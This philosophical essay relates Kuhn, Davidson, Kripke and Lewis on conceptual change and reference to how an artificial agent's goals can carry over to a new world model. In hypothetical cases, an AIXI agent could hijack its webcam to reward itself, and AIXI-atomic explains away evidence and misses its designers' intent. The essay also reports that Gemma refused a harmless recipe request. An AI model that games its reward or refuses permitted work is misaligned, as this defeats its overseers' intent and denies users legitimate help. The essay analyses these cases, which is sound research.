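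McDonough concluded that Kuhn had conflated two rules. The first forbids kinds within a single taxonomy from overlapping, but the periodic table shows that chemists do not follow it. The second says that kinds from different taxonomies are incompatible if they cut across one another. McDonough kept only the second rule because it is the one that explains what happened to "planet".

Even the rule that McDonough kept seems too strong. In *Natural Kinds and Crosscutting Categories*, Khalidi (1998) had pointed out that fleas are both parasites and insects, tapeworms are parasites but not insects, and flies are insects but not parasites. The categories of parasitology therefore cut across those of zoology, and neither set translates into the other, yet nobody thinks the two sciences are rivals. Khalidi argues that this is because they serve different interests. Zoologists want to know how organisms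 are related by descent, whereas parasitologists want to know how some organisms live off others. Classical and relativistic mechanics served roughly the same interests, so they did compete.

If Khalidi is right, overlap alone does not exclude an old kind from a new taxonomy. Astronomers had to abandon Ptolemy's category of planets because the expectations attached to it were false. Once Copernicans dropped those expectations, they could say little about the Sun, the Moon and Mars as a group except that all three move against the background of the stars. This group is of little use to a physicist, but an agent could still have a goal about it.

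### Visiting every planet

Suppose an agent who believes Ptolemy wants to visit every planet, and then accepts Copernicus's theory. (Kuhn used the planets as an example, but the traveller is not his.) It could restate its goal in at least three ways:

- **The old list.** Visit the Sun, the Moon, Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn.
- **The wandering lights.** Visit whatever moves against the fixed stars as seen from the earth.
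- **The new kind.** Visit whatever Copernicus's theory counts as a planet, meaning a body that circles the sun as the Earth does.

Apart from comets, the old list and the wandering lights would have sent the agent to the same seven places in 1600. The new kind drops the Sun and the Moon and adds the Earth. Adding the Earth doesn't change how an agent that starts there ranks its plans, because it has already visited the Earth and every plan scores one extra point. Only an agent that started elsewhere, such as on the Moon, would have to travel to the Earth.

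Dropping the Sun and the Moon changes what the agent should do. Suppose the agent earns one point for each body it visits and has enough fuel to reach either the Moon or Mars, but not both. Under the old list, both trips earn a point, so the agent may as well take the shorter one to the Moon. Under the new kind, only the trip to Mars earns a point. Now suppose the agent has already visited Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. It has finished under the new kind, but under the old list it still has to visit the Moon and then the Sun, where it would be destroyed.

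The agent must also decide whether "wandering lights" means lights that wander in its own sky or in the sky as seen from the Earth. An observer on Mars would see the Earth wander among the stars, but not Mars. On the first reading, an agent that lands on Mars has to fly back to visit the Earth, while on the second it can carry on to Jupiter. The agent's goal under Ptolemy did not distinguish between these readings, because in that astronomy the Earth was the only place from which anyone would look at the sky.

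### Keeping the list

The strongest objection is that a goal does not have to name a natural kind. The agent can admit that the Sun, the Moon and Mars have little in common and still want to visit them. McDonough discusses Ian Hacking's reading of Kuhn. Hacking held that a scientific revolution changes the kinds into which scientists sort individuals, but not the individuals themselves. A Copernican can still point to all seven individuals on the old list of planets, so the agent can aim to visit them without a theory of what they have in common.

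Khalidi's account of interests supports the objection. He notes that everyday classifications of animals often survive alongside the scientific ones because people use them for other purposes. Folk classifications of disease have mostly given way to medical ones, since patients and doctors both want the patient to get better. By the same reasoning, a traveller who wants to see the lights that his ancestors worshipped has no reason to adopt Copernicus's class, but one who wants to find other worlds like the earth probably should.

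Khalidi adds that an interest cannot justify a category that fails as science. Scientists expect a category to cover something, to have clear criteria and to appear in regularities and explanations. A goal seems to need only the first two. This concedes a real point to the objector, and it means the old goal carries over intact if the agent wanted those seven bodies in particular.

Most agents with a goal about "every planet" would want something more open-ended, and new discoveries bring this out. In 1610 Galileo found four bodies circling Jupiter, and he called them planets. In 1781 William Herschel found Uranus. The three restatements treat these bodies differently:

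| Body | Old list | Wandering lights | New kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, Moon | Visit | Visit | Skip |
| Earth | Skip | Skip | Visit |
| Jupiter's four large moons | Skip | Visit, if telescopes are allowed | Skip |
| Uranus | Skip | Visit | Visit |

The old list excludes Uranus only because whoever drew it up had never heard of it. If a Ptolemaic astronomer had spotted an eighth wanderer in the year 150, he would presumably have called it a planet, and the agent would have wanted to go there too. A list cannot be extended to new cases without a rule, and the two rules in the table classify Jupiter's moons differently.

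Astronomers have had to revise the Copernican category of planet as well. They counted Ceres as a planet when they found it in 1801 but later reclassified it, and they counted Pluto as one from 1930 until 2006. An agent that adopts the new category therefore has to decide whether to use "planet" as Copernicus understood it or for whatever astronomers currently call a planet.

Kuhn's own example of an awkward discovery was the platypus, which has fur and feeds its young on milk but also has a bill and lays eggs. Mladenović recounts that eighteenth-century naturalists wondered whether it was a mammal, a bird, a reptile or a hoax. A zookeeper told to keep animals that suckle their young in one house and animals that lay eggs in another could follow these instructions for years without trouble. But if a platypus arrived, both instructions would apply, and he couldn't tell from them which to follow.

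### How much the historical cases prove

"Planet" is one of Kuhn's best examples, which is a reason not to generalise from it too quickly. Moti Mizrahi has argued that there is little support for taxonomic incommensurability, the thesis that a revolution replaces old concepts with new ones that are incompatible with them because the two theories classify things differently. As Aberdein (2018) sets it out in *Redefining Revolutions*, Mizrahi's argument has one part for those who think the thesis follows from changes of reference and another for those who think history supports it.

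Mizrahi replies to the first group that a term's reference can change without making the old and new concepts incompatible, so evidence of such a change does not prove incompatibility. Pluto is an example, though not one Mizrahi gives. When astronomers reclassified Pluto in 2006, the extension of "planet" changed, but the new vocabulary could still describe the old class exactly, as the eight planets and Pluto.

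He replies to the second group that a few chosen episodes are weak evidence for a general thesis, particularly when other episodes contradict it. He describes a revolution in medicine in which the concepts stayed continuous, and offers it only as a reason to believe the opposite conclusion, not as a refutation. Someone with roughly equal numbers of cases on each side should probably suspend judgement.

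Aberdein asked what must be added to a change of reference to produce incommensurability, and he took his example from mathematics. For decades, many topologists expected a certain series of maps between high-dimensional spheres to continue forever, an idea known as the World Without End Hypothesis, and they built further conjectures on it. In 2009 Michael Hill, Michael Hopkins and Douglas Ravenel announced a proof that the series stops early. Most of the objects the topologists had been studying do not exist, yet everybody still understands the conjectures about them, much as Mizrahi would expect.

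In Aberdein's view, the topologists lost explanatory power, because results that had made sense under the hypothesis became mysterious. He suggests that this kind of loss, which philosophers call *Kuhn loss*, is the missing ingredient, and notes that it does not seem to occur in Mizrahi's examples of changed reference.

This may show that Mizrahi's examples are unrepresentative, but it does not obviously answer him. He was asking for evidence that concepts are incompatible, and the topologists lost an explanation while still understanding all the concepts in it.

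Whichever side of this argument is right, the traveller may understand both senses of "planet" and still not know whether to go to the Moon. But Mizrahi's point about evidence does apply to goals. An agent cannot infer from a handful of famous revolutions how often new theories will cut across the categories it cares about, and this may happen rarely.

Aberdein also observes that a series of changes can lose something important even if each change seems to preserve everything important, just as a series of barely distinguishable shades can lead from red to blue. An agent that revises its goals after every small improvement to its world model might find no cause for concern at any step. To notice the drift, it would have to compare its current goals with its original ones.

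### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

In all these cases, someone who redraws a category also decides what the goal is about. A thought experiment about artificial agents shows this with a goal that looks fully precise. Engineers build a machine to make as much diamond as possible, and define the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. They know about atoms but not nuclei, so the machine's world model has only one kind of carbon atom.

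The machine then discovers that atoms have nuclei made of protons and neutrons. Nearly all carbon is carbon-12, which has six of each, but a little is carbon-14, which has six protons and eight neutrons. Both form the same chemical bonds. The machine has to decide whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts.

Chemists count both carbon-12 and carbon-14 as carbon because they classify atoms by the number of protons, which suits the purposes of chemistry. The machine could do the same, or it could count only carbon-12, which made up nearly all the diamonds its makers had ever seen. Suppose it can build either a tiny diamond with 100 qualifying atoms, all carbon-14, or one with 90, all carbon-12. The carbon-14 diamond scores higher, 100 to 90, if the machine classifies atoms by protons, but the carbon-12 diamond scores higher, 90 to 0, if it counts only carbon-12. The old goal does not determine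 which way to count, because no state of the old model distinguished the two sorts of atom.

A machine that wants its diamonds to last should make them from carbon-12, whether or not it thinks carbon-14 diamonds count. Carbon-14 is radioactive, and half of any quantity turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. An atom deep inside the crystal counts as diamond only while it and its four neighbours are all still carbon. In a carbon-14 diamond, the chance of that after 5,700 years is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, even if the rest of the crystal holds together. The machine can choose carbon-12 after learning about this decay, without making a new decision about values. But no measurement can settle whether a freshly made carbon-14 diamond is worth anything at all.

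The same difficulty arises with the word "person", where more is at stake. People who care about persons usually think of whole human beings, and most of what they meet either clearly is one or clearly is not. Suppose they come to think of a mind as made up of parts, such as brain regions and abilities like planning, empathy and language. Chimpanzees have some of these parts. They can work out how to get what they want, and they show empathy, but they have a smaller frontal cortex than humans and do not use recursive grammar, in which phrases can contain other phrases of the same kind.

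Two people could agree on all of these facts and still disagree about how much to care about chimpanzees. Anyone who defined "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities would have to decide how much of each is enough, and the definition would then either include chimpanzees or exclude them. They might think they were updating an old word to fit neuroscience, but they would also be deciding how people should treat chimpanzees.

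## Using the old concepts alongside the new

An agent might avoid such decisions by never restating its goal. It could use the new model to predict the results of its actions and keep its old concepts for judging those results. For example, a convert to Copernican astronomy would use it to plot a course to Mars, but would still use Ptolemy's list of planets to judge whether Mars was worth visiting.

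For this to work, the agent has to keep understanding concepts that its new theory cannot express and combine them with the new ones every time it makes a decision. Philosophers have doubted that anyone can do either.

### Davidson's case against untranslatable schemes

The American philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that such concepts exist. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he attacked the view that people in different cultures or periods sort experience by systems of categories that do not translate into one another, a view he attributed to Kuhn and Feyerabend.

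Davidson began by tying schemes to languages. People whose languages translate into each other share a scheme, however different their words, so two schemes can differ only where translation fails. He then asked whether translation could fail completely. If it did, nobody could translate any significant part of the other language into ours, and he asked what would then make it count as a language.

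One common answer is that a language organises the world or our experience of it. Davidson replied that a person can organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts, but would be bewildered by an order to leave those alone and organise the closet itself. In the same way, a language can organise the world only by sorting the things in it. To say that speakers of another language sort them differently, we have to pick out the same things they do, which means their language is already much like ours.

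Another answer is that a language, or the theory its speakers hold, fits the evidence. But a theory that fitted all possible evidence would be true, so a scheme quite different from ours would have to be largely true but untranslatable. Davidson thought we could not make sense of this, because we do not understand truth apart from translation. He relied on a test that the logician Alfred Tarski had devised for theories of truth. A theory of truth for German, for example, must yield statements such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white." The words after "if and only if" translate the German sentence, so we could not write such a statement for a language we could not translate.

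Davidson was more lenient about partial failures of translation. He accepted that a language may have a word with no equivalent in another, and that we can understand the gap because we can translate much of the rest. But he denied that any evidence could force us to call it a difference in concepts rather than in beliefs. Suppose a ketch sails past and your companion admires the "yawl". Both boats have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands. She may have misjudged the position of the mast, or she may use the word differently, which is more likely if she had a good view. An interpreter has to work out beliefs and meanings together, and can start only by assuming that the speaker is right about most things. Davidson called this assumption charity. An interpreter who makes it will never find that other people's concepts are radically unlike their own.

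He also said that Kuhn described science before a revolution brilliantly, but in "our post-revolutionary idiom". If nobody can translate the old science into modern terms, it is hard to see how Kuhn's readers learned what it was.

### Learning a language without translating it

Kuhn argued that historians understand old scientific texts by learning some of the old language. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, he agreed that with enough imagination and effort, a speaker of one language can understand anything said in another, but he denied that this requires translation. When a passage seems to be nonsense, a historian looks for a few related words that the writer used differently and learns to use them as the writer did. For instance, the word translated as "motion" in Aristotle covers every change that has two end points, not just change of place. Until 1907, Planck used "energy element" to mean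 a mental division of a continuous range of energies. Readers who take it to mean an indivisible packet of energy, as later physicists did, misunderstand his early papers.

Kuhn used "translation" in a narrow sense, to mean following a manual that replaces each string of words with a string in the other language and never turns a truth into a falsehood. He thought that often no such manual exists. The translator of an old scientific text then has to choose which aspects of the original to keep, much like the translator of a poem, and no choice is simply the right one. But someone can learn both languages without being able to write the manual, and Kuhn later said that this process "produces bilinguals, not translators".

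Children learn their first language without translating it, since they have no earlier language to translate it into. Sankey (1990), in *In defence of untranslatability*, added that if people had to translate a foreign language before they could understand it, nobody could have translated one in the first place. He also answered the complaint about Kuhn's idiom by arguing that translation fails between two small parts of English, the vocabularies of the phlogiston theory and of Lavoisier's chemistry. A historian can use the rest of English to explain why neither vocabulary can define certain terms of the other.

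Kuhn therefore accepted a good deal of Davidson's argument. He agreed that schemes differ where translation fails, and since he never claimed that it fails completely, he could accept Davidson's point about wholly alien languages. He rejected the premise that we can understand people only by translating their words into ones we already have. Davidson rejected Kuhn's assumption that there is a fact about whether a scientist has changed a concept or only a belief. Kuhn later tied conceptual schemes less closely to language, describing a scheme as a way of operating of a mental module that a creature needs before it can have beliefs. He thought animals had such a module.

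Kuhn seems to be right about understanding. Davidson could still reply that a historian who has learned the word "phlogiston" has merely added it to her English and can now translate it as itself. Kuhn allowed for such additions but thought them peculiar. He wrote that speakers must keep the added terms "rigidly segregated" for a special purpose if the enlarged vocabulary is to go on serving its ordinary uses. The historian, for example, does not use "phlogiston" to predict fires. It is probably not worth arguing over whether she has one language with a segregated part or two languages, since either would let an agent accept a new theory and still know what it used to want.

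Davidson's point about concepts and beliefs is more troublesome. He imagined being a Minister of Scientific Language who orders a citizen to talk about bodily states instead of emotions and thoughts. The citizen complies, but the Minister cannot tell whether anything except the words has changed, because the citizen may be using the new phrases just as he used the old words. An engineer who replaced "pain" in a machine's goals with the name of some brain state could be in the same position. Conversely, a machine might keep the word "pain" but gradually come to use it for something else.

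### Mixing two vocabularies in one decision

A person who understands both sets of concepts cannot necessarily use them together. Kuhn warned that a bilingual speaker must always remember which community's language the conversation is in. Feyerabend wrote in 1962, in a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that a person may use concepts from incommensurable theories on different occasions but may not use both kinds "in the same argument". For example, they may not report their observations in one theory's concepts and explain them in the other's.

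Neither of them was writing about decisions, and the next step is not theirs. An agent that predicts with a new model and evaluates with an old one seems to break Feyerabend's rule every time it acts. In the usual theory of rational choice, an agent takes the action a with the highest *expected utility*, which is

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) U(s),

the sum, over all states s, of the probability that a leads to s times the utility of s. Each product needs both numbers for the same state. The household robot from the first section has probabilities for arrangements of particles and utilities for scenes with coins and sofas in them, so there is no state for which it has both.

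The best answer is to supply a bridge, which is the function f from particles to household scenes that the robot needed all along. Then

EU(a) = Σ P(s′ | a) U(f(s′)).

This mixes the old and new concepts less than it seems to, because the robot can group all the arrangements that amount to the same scene and add up their probabilities. It then has a probability and a utility for each scene, and the rest of the calculation doesn't refer to particles. Feyerabend would have little reason to object to that calculation, but he could object to f, since a bridge has to refer to both arrangements of particles and household scenes.

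Often f is easy to find, because most words belong to neither of the competing theories. "Wall" is not a term of either theory of motion, so the medieval gunner can use Newton's physics to calculate the probability of breaching one. But if he wants impetus for its own sake, f has to specify whether a Newtonian cannonball has any, and neither his new probabilities nor his old utilities determine that.

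Small gaps in a bridge can decide what the agent does. Suppose the robot scores 1 for having a coin in its jar and 0 otherwise, and that coins never melted in its old physics. Its new physics gives these chances of what it will bring back from two places:

| | Intact coin | Half-melted coin | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the fireplace | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Search under the sofa | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

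If f counts a half-melted coin as a coin, the fireplace has an expected utility of 0.8 and the sofa 0.5. If f does not count it, the fireplace drops to 0.2 and the robot should try the sofa. Better physics would improve the figures in the table, but it would not determine whether f should count the half-melted coin.

### An agent that keeps its first physics

A more drastic plan is to keep the old model for everything, prediction included. A thought experiment about the diamond-making machine applies this plan in full. It starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent whose computing power is vast compared with the size of its surroundings. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to the data and rewards it receives, and gives more weight to simpler ones.

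It is hard to give AIXI a goal about diamonds. Its hypotheses are arbitrary programs that predict, say, the next signal from its webcam. One of these programs may contain a detailed model of the world, but nobody knows how to identify which parts of the model represent diamonds. Rewarding AIXI for pictures of diamonds wouldn't solve the problem, because it could take over the webcam and show itself unlimited pictures of them.

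So the designers, who know about atoms but not nuclei, restrict the hypotheses. In AIXI-atomic, every hypothesis is a simulated universe of classical atoms. Each atom has a label for its element and a list of the atoms bonded to it, so the program can now count diamond by reading the labels and lists. The designers also patch the physics to match everything they have observed so far, and give the agent a fixed rule for working out what its webcam would show in each simulated universe.

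AIXI-atomic then sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. It cannot conclude that atoms have nuclei, because none of its hypotheses includes nuclei. It has to find the simplest universe of classical atoms that would produce the same webcam images. That universe contains an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, which simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. So the agent tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the computer. It is far from clear what this would lead it to do in our universe, but there is little reason to expect many diamonds.

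Another agent would behave in just the same way. This one admits that it almost certainly lives in a world of quarks, but it values only diamonds made of indivisible atoms and so gives every quark world the same utility, c. Let ε be the small probability it still gives to a world of classical atoms, and suppose that its actions do not affect ε. Then

EU(a) = (1 − ε)c + ε × (the expected utility of a in atomic worlds).

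The first term is the same for every action, so the agent's choice depends only on the second, however small ε is. Even if ε were one in a trillion, the agent would pass up the chance to turn a real mountain into diamond if some other action might add a single gemstone to the atomic world.

One participant in the online discussion of such cases argued instead that an agent can never abandon its original terms if its hypotheses and utilities are both stated in them. It will become more and more confused, or it will build a model of its new observations inside the old physics, but its utility function will still apply unchanged. On this view, the agent never has an ontological crisis. He added that a utility function written by human designers may no longer match reality in the way they intended.

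He is right by the definition of an ontological crisis, since AIXI-atomic has a utility for every world it can represent. But it keeps its goal well defined by explaining away all the evidence against its assumptions about the world. That may be enough for the agent, but it doesn't ensure that the agent will make the diamonds its designers wanted.

An agent that uses the new physics to predict and the old physics only to evaluate would not invent the giant computer. It would still make no diamonds if its bridge counted only atoms without parts as carbon, because then nothing in the real world would count as diamond under f. A sensible machine would probably keep several levels of description at once, with wings for aerodynamics, atoms for chemistry and nuclei for nuclear engineering, and would not require the things it valued to belong to the lowest level. It could also ask its programmers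 which bridge they wanted, provided its old concept of "programmer" still applied to them. If it had defined programmers as beings made of indivisible carbon atoms, it would not recognize any real person as one.

### How people manage

Dai, who came up with the household robot example, believed that people already use two vocabularies. In his account, we leave our everyday world model and our wishes unchanged, and add rules of thumb for using physics formulas in limited circumstances to improve our predictions. For example, engineers correct the clocks on navigation satellites for the effects of relativity, while a driver who relies on those satellites still wants to get home. Dai thought this approach rather clever because it spares us from deciding which particle movements are pain or make up oneself.

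Evolution may explain why using the old concepts alongside the new comes so naturally. People evolved ways of representing colours, landscapes and other people, along with desires that attach to those representations. The thought of a friend in trouble sets off concern, but the thought of a configuration of atoms does not, even if the atoms are the friend. Some people who learn that everything is made of atoms conclude that this leaves no room for love, perhaps because they are looking for it in a representation their desires were never attached to.

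Dai expected the arrangement to fail if minds no longer came one to a body, as in a future where people have unfamiliar kinds of minds, run as huge numbers of copies on strange hardware, or merge into groups with no clear boundaries between individuals. In our everyday model, exactly one object has the label "self". Suppose a machine will replace a woman tonight with ten exact copies of her, and one of them will wake up with a toothache (the example is not Dai's). She may treat this as a certain toothache, a one-in-ten chance of a toothache, or somebody else's toothache, and she would pay a different amount to prevent it in each case. The bridge can't be used to choose among these, because her old model has no situation with ten of her in it. Similarly, a democrat who wants everyone's views to count equally would have to decide whether the woman now has ten votes.

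People who want to prevent pain already face milder difficulties. They disagree about when a fetus becomes able to feel pain and which animals can feel it, and some of that disagreement may remain however much they learn about nerves.

### Utilities without complete physical states

Abram Demski, an AI researcher, traced much of the trouble to reductive utility, his name for the idea that utilities belong to complete physical states of the universe. On this view, an agent needs the right physics before it can want anything. Its utility function has to pick out whatever the agent cares about, such as beauty or consciousness, from a description of quarks, and the function's inputs have to change whenever the physics changes.

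Demski proposed to start with the things the agent can think about. He drew on a theory of choice due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which both probabilities and utilities attach to *events*. An event here is anything a proposition can describe, such as that there is a coin in the jar. The agent can join events with "and", "or" and "not", but it never needs one that describes the whole universe, and such complete events need not even exist. What it does need is for its utilities to be consistent when it divides an event E into cases according to whether some other event A happens:

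U(E) = [P(E and A) × U(E and A) + P(E and not A) × U(E and not A)] / P(E).

If a silver coin is worth 10 to the robot and any other coin 2, and a quarter of the coins it finds are silver, then finding a coin is worth ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 2, or 4.

In one of Demski's examples, an agent gets a utility of 10 if it ever pushes a button and −10 if it never does. A program that computes the utility of a complete history by reading it one day at a time will never finish if the button is never pushed, because a later push always remains possible. An agent that reasons about events needs only a probability that it will push the button eventually. If it starts with a chance of ½ that it never will, ¼ that it will on the first day, ⅛ on the second and so on, its expected utility is 0. After one day without a push, the chance of ever pushing falls to ⅓ and the expected utility to about −3.3. After two days,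 they fall to ⅕ and −6. The agent therefore has an excellent reason to push the button now, which it can find without evaluating an infinite history.

A critic replied that this depends on convenient probabilities. Someone might pick a computer program at random and arrange for the push to come on day n if and only if the program halts after n steps. The agent could then calculate the probability that the push comes within any finite number of days, but no procedure could calculate the probability that it ever comes. The critic also doubted that realistic agents need utilities of this kind.

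Assigning utility to events is attractive because an agent with a new world model can keep all its old events. When the robot learns particle physics, it gains events about particles, and "there is a coin in the jar" remains an event with the same utility as before. Tables and quarks have equal standing, since the agent infers both from its experience.

But the robot still needs a bridge between the two sorts of event. To value an arrangement of particles s′ consistently, it needs P(coin | s′), the probability that there is a coin in the jar given that arrangement. For an intact coin this is close to 1. For the half-melted one, the robot might put it at ½, which makes the fireplace worth 0.2 + 0.6 × ½ = 0.5, the same as the sofa. But it is odd to call this a probability, because the robot may already know where every particle is, and no further observation would reveal whether the thing is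 a coin. The ½ is perhaps better read as a decision to give the half-melted coin half credit.

Putting old and new kinds into one set of events is also what Kuhn's no-overlap principle was meant to prevent. In Demski's scheme, if the gunner becomes certain that no cannonball has impetus, the event "this ball has impetus" has probability zero, and the formula for its utility divides by zero. If he keeps a little doubt, the utility stays defined, but a gunner who cared only about impetus would then base every decision on the small chance that he is wrong, as AIXI-atomic does.

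The critic thought that Demski had described a real problem but only hinted at a solution, without specifying the language in which the agent forms its propositions or how observations should change their utilities. The critic preferred to keep a utility function but define it over large-scale states, such as people and their circumstances, and to let the agent learn finer physics as a more detailed account of how those states change. Demski worried that an agent with no opinion about microscopic matters would fear that any experiment creating unusual conditions might destroy the world. The critic answered that such an agent would not be wholly ignorant, because its beliefs would include many detailed theories compatible with its large-scale picture. That seems a fair answer to the worry about experiments, but it doesn't help the woman with ten copies, because her problem is with the large-scale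 picture itself.

### New words for machine concepts

People who work with an AI system have to relate their concepts to the system's, much as the agent has to relate its old concepts to its new ones. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, even where they seem to share a word such as "sentiment". They argue that people and machines need new shared words, both for human concepts that machines should learn and for machine concepts that people should learn.

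They add a word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents it, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Anyone who avoids the new word therefore gets exactly the original model, which is about as strict as the segregation Kuhn wanted can be.

The researchers tried it on a model called Gemma. In one test, Gemma guessed a number from 1 to 9. It strongly favored 5 and 7, so after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of having hit a number picked at random, whereas truly random guessing reaches 69% after ten. A new word trained to mean "varied" raised its chances considerably. Another new word stood for what Gemma counted as a good answer, and was trained on answers that Gemma had scored high or low. Gemma scored its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when asked for "extremely" good ones in this sense, and 3.2 when asked for "extremely not" good ones.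 When asked for an "extremely not" good tiramisu recipe, it declined and warned against cooking with hazardous ingredients.

Hewitt and colleagues concede that people might be able to describe any machine concept in existing words, at sufficient length. But they argue that the descriptions would be too cumbersome to use, as if English had no word for "house" and so none for "houseboat". This claim is much weaker than Kuhn's, and Davidson could have accepted it. A chess study they cite is closer to what Kuhn had in mind. Researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to four leading grandmasters.

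Using a separate word for what a machine counts as good also keeps its users from assuming that the machine's standard matches their own, so they can ask where the two differ. Refusals were often among the answers Gemma scored lowest, but someone who had asked how to make a poison might well have scored them differently from their neighbours.

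## What the old terms referred to

An agent might lose its old concepts and still keep track of the things they referred to. A child who thinks peanuts grow on trees still asks for the same food after learning that they grow underground. The main philosophical reply to Kuhn and Feyerabend generalises from cases like this. It is that terms can keep referring to the same things even when a new theory changes what they mean. If so, an agent's goal can keep the same object even when the agent's ideas about that object change a great deal.

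### Sense and reference

Israel Scheffler gave this reply in *Science and Subjectivity* (1967). He used the logician Gottlob Frege's distinction between an expression's *sense*, roughly the way it presents a thing, and the thing it refers to. "The morning star" and "the evening star" differ in sense, but both refer to Venus. If one traveller is bound for the morning star and another for the evening star, they are going to the same place, even if both would deny it. Scheffler argued that two theories can likewise contradict each other about a thing as long as both refer to it, however differently they conceive of it.

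Sankey points out that two theories can disagree about the same things even if their terms only partly overlap in what they refer to. Ptolemy and Copernicus both counted Mars as a planet, so they could disagree about how it moves. A partial overlap is less helpful for a goal. The traveller who wanted to visit every planet can tell that he should still visit Mars, but not whether he should still visit the Moon, which only Ptolemy counted as a planet.

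Scheffler's reply also assumes that reference stays the same when theories change, and Kuhn and Feyerabend had denied that it always does. According to Sankey, they tended to assume the *description theory* of reference, in which a term refers to whatever fits the description its users associate with it. If that description comes from a scientific theory, a change of theory changes the description, and the term may then refer to something else, or to nothing. Scheffler therefore needs an account in which reference depends less on what people believe.

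### Naming from a sample

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed the *causal theory* of reference in the 1970s. On this theory, somebody introduces a name in the presence of a sample, and other people learn the name from that person and pass it on. Later speakers refer to whatever the name was first given to, even if they describe it incorrectly. When Herschel first saw Uranus in 1781, he took it for a comet, but he was still talking about Uranus. An assistant whose job was to keep the telescope on "Herschel's comet" could have kept doing the same job after astronomers decided that it was a planet.

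Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, imagined a planet just like ours except that the liquid that looks and behaves like water is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. He argued that "water" refers to something different there, even among people who know no chemistry, because their samples are different. Norton (2017), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, objects that no other compound could match all of water's measurable properties. But real look-alikes illustrate much the same point. A prospector in 1700 who wanted gold did not want fool's gold, even if he couldn't tell them apart and had no idea what gold was. If goals work like this, an agent can have a definite goal long before it has the theory needed to state it properly.

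Any sample belongs to many kinds, and the causal theory has trouble explaining which of them a term refers to. If someone points at a cat and says "cat", the word might apply to cats, furry things, four-legged things or everything alive. Norton and Sankey both conclude that the speaker has to add some description. Quantities are harder still, because nobody can pick out temperature just by pointing at a hot oven. The same difficulty arises for the machine that makes diamonds. Its makers could show it a tray of real diamonds and ask for more of the same, but examining them would not reveal whether "the same" meant carbon or carbon-12.

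The theory can also make reference too easy. Nineteenth-century astronomers tried to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit by positing a planet closer to the sun, which they named Vulcan. Einstein later traced the irregularity to the curvature of space and time around the sun. Astronomers sensibly say that Vulcan does not exist, but if a name refers to whatever caused people to introduce it, Vulcan does exist and is a curvature. In *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, Cummiskey (2010) argues that only a theory of reference that combines causes with descriptions can account for scientific terms that fail to refer.

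A term's reference can also change after people introduce the term. Sankey gives "atom", "electron" and "gene" as examples where this seems to have happened. The philosopher Michael Devitt illustrated how it can happen with a story about two cats. A visitor has heard about a family's cat, Nana, but has never seen her. Somebody then points at the neighbour's cat, Jemima, and says, "This is Nana." From then on, the visitor's use of "Nana" is linked to both cats. If the family later asks him to feed Nana, he will probably feed Jemima, and on Devitt's account there may be no fact about which cat he now means by the name.

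### Descriptions that need only fit roughly

David Lewis kept the idea that descriptions fix reference, but stated exactly how they do it. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), he considered a theory T that introduces some new terms, τ₁ to τₙ, and states it as a single sentence. He then replaced the new terms with variables:

T[τ₁, …, τₙ] becomes T[x₁, …, xₙ].

All the other words keep the meanings they had before the theory was introduced. A set of things *realises* the theory if it makes the formula with the variables true. If exactly one set realises the theory, the new terms name its members, in order. If none does, the terms name nothing. Lewis held that they also name nothing if several sets realise the theory, because any choice among them would be arbitrary.

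If this rule is applied strictly, a single mistake in a theory leaves its terms with nothing to name, which is also the drawback of Feyerabend's view. Lewis therefore held that if nothing realises T but one set of things comes close enough, the terms name those things. In effect, a slightly weaker theory T′, which leaves out the mistake, introduces the terms. Kuhn said that part of what Copernicus's critics meant by "earth" was fixed position. Once we drop that clause, the planet under their feet fits everything else they believed about the earth, and nothing else comes close. A goal about the earth therefore keeps its object. In Lewis's view, nothing comes close to realising phlogiston theory, so "phlogiston" names nothing.

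Lewis did not say how closely a thing must match what people believe about it for their word to refer to it, and some goals depend on the answer. A medieval gunner's word "impetus" referred to momentum if momentum matches his beliefs about impetus closely enough, and otherwise to nothing.

Later philosophers used both descriptions and causes to explain what a term refers to. Stathis Psillos holds that a term refers to a thing only if the thing is the source of the information people associate with the term and fits a core description of what the thing does. In *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, Hao adds the experimental conditions to the description so that it can remain exactly true when the theory changes. "The gas that comes off the red calx of mercury when heated" seems to be such a description. The chemist in the first section used it for the gas she wanted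 to bottle, and her goal survived the change of theory intact.

Sankey thinks that a combined theory of this kind secures enough overlap in reference to remove the problem of incommensurable meaning entirely. That overlap may suffice for comparing theories, which requires only some common subject. But an agent needs to know what the particular terms in its goal referred to, and those terms might fall outside the overlap.

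### Two goals about phlogiston

Suppose a chemist in the 1770s wants to produce dephlogisticated air and to remove phlogiston from the room. After she accepts Lavoisier's theory, the various accounts of reference have different implications for what she should do.

Philip Kitcher argued in 1978 that "dephlogisticated air" referred to different things on different occasions. The German chemist Georg Stahl had used "phlogiston" for the substance that burning bodies give off. When chemists followed his definition and used "dephlogisticated air" to mean air without that substance, the phrase referred to nothing. But Priestley also used it for the gas he had collected and breathed, and then it referred to oxygen. Kitcher used the term *reference potential* for the set of events that can fix what a term refers to on a given occasion. He later built a general account of conceptual change on the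 idea and applied it to the history of genetics in *Genes* (1982).

Kitcher used the principle of humanity to decide what a speaker meant on a given occasion. Under this principle, interpreters assume that the speaker's beliefs and desires relate to each other and to the world as much like their own as possible. If Priestley says that breathing dephlogisticated air made him feel light, we should take him to mean the gas he had inhaled, because that is what we would have meant.

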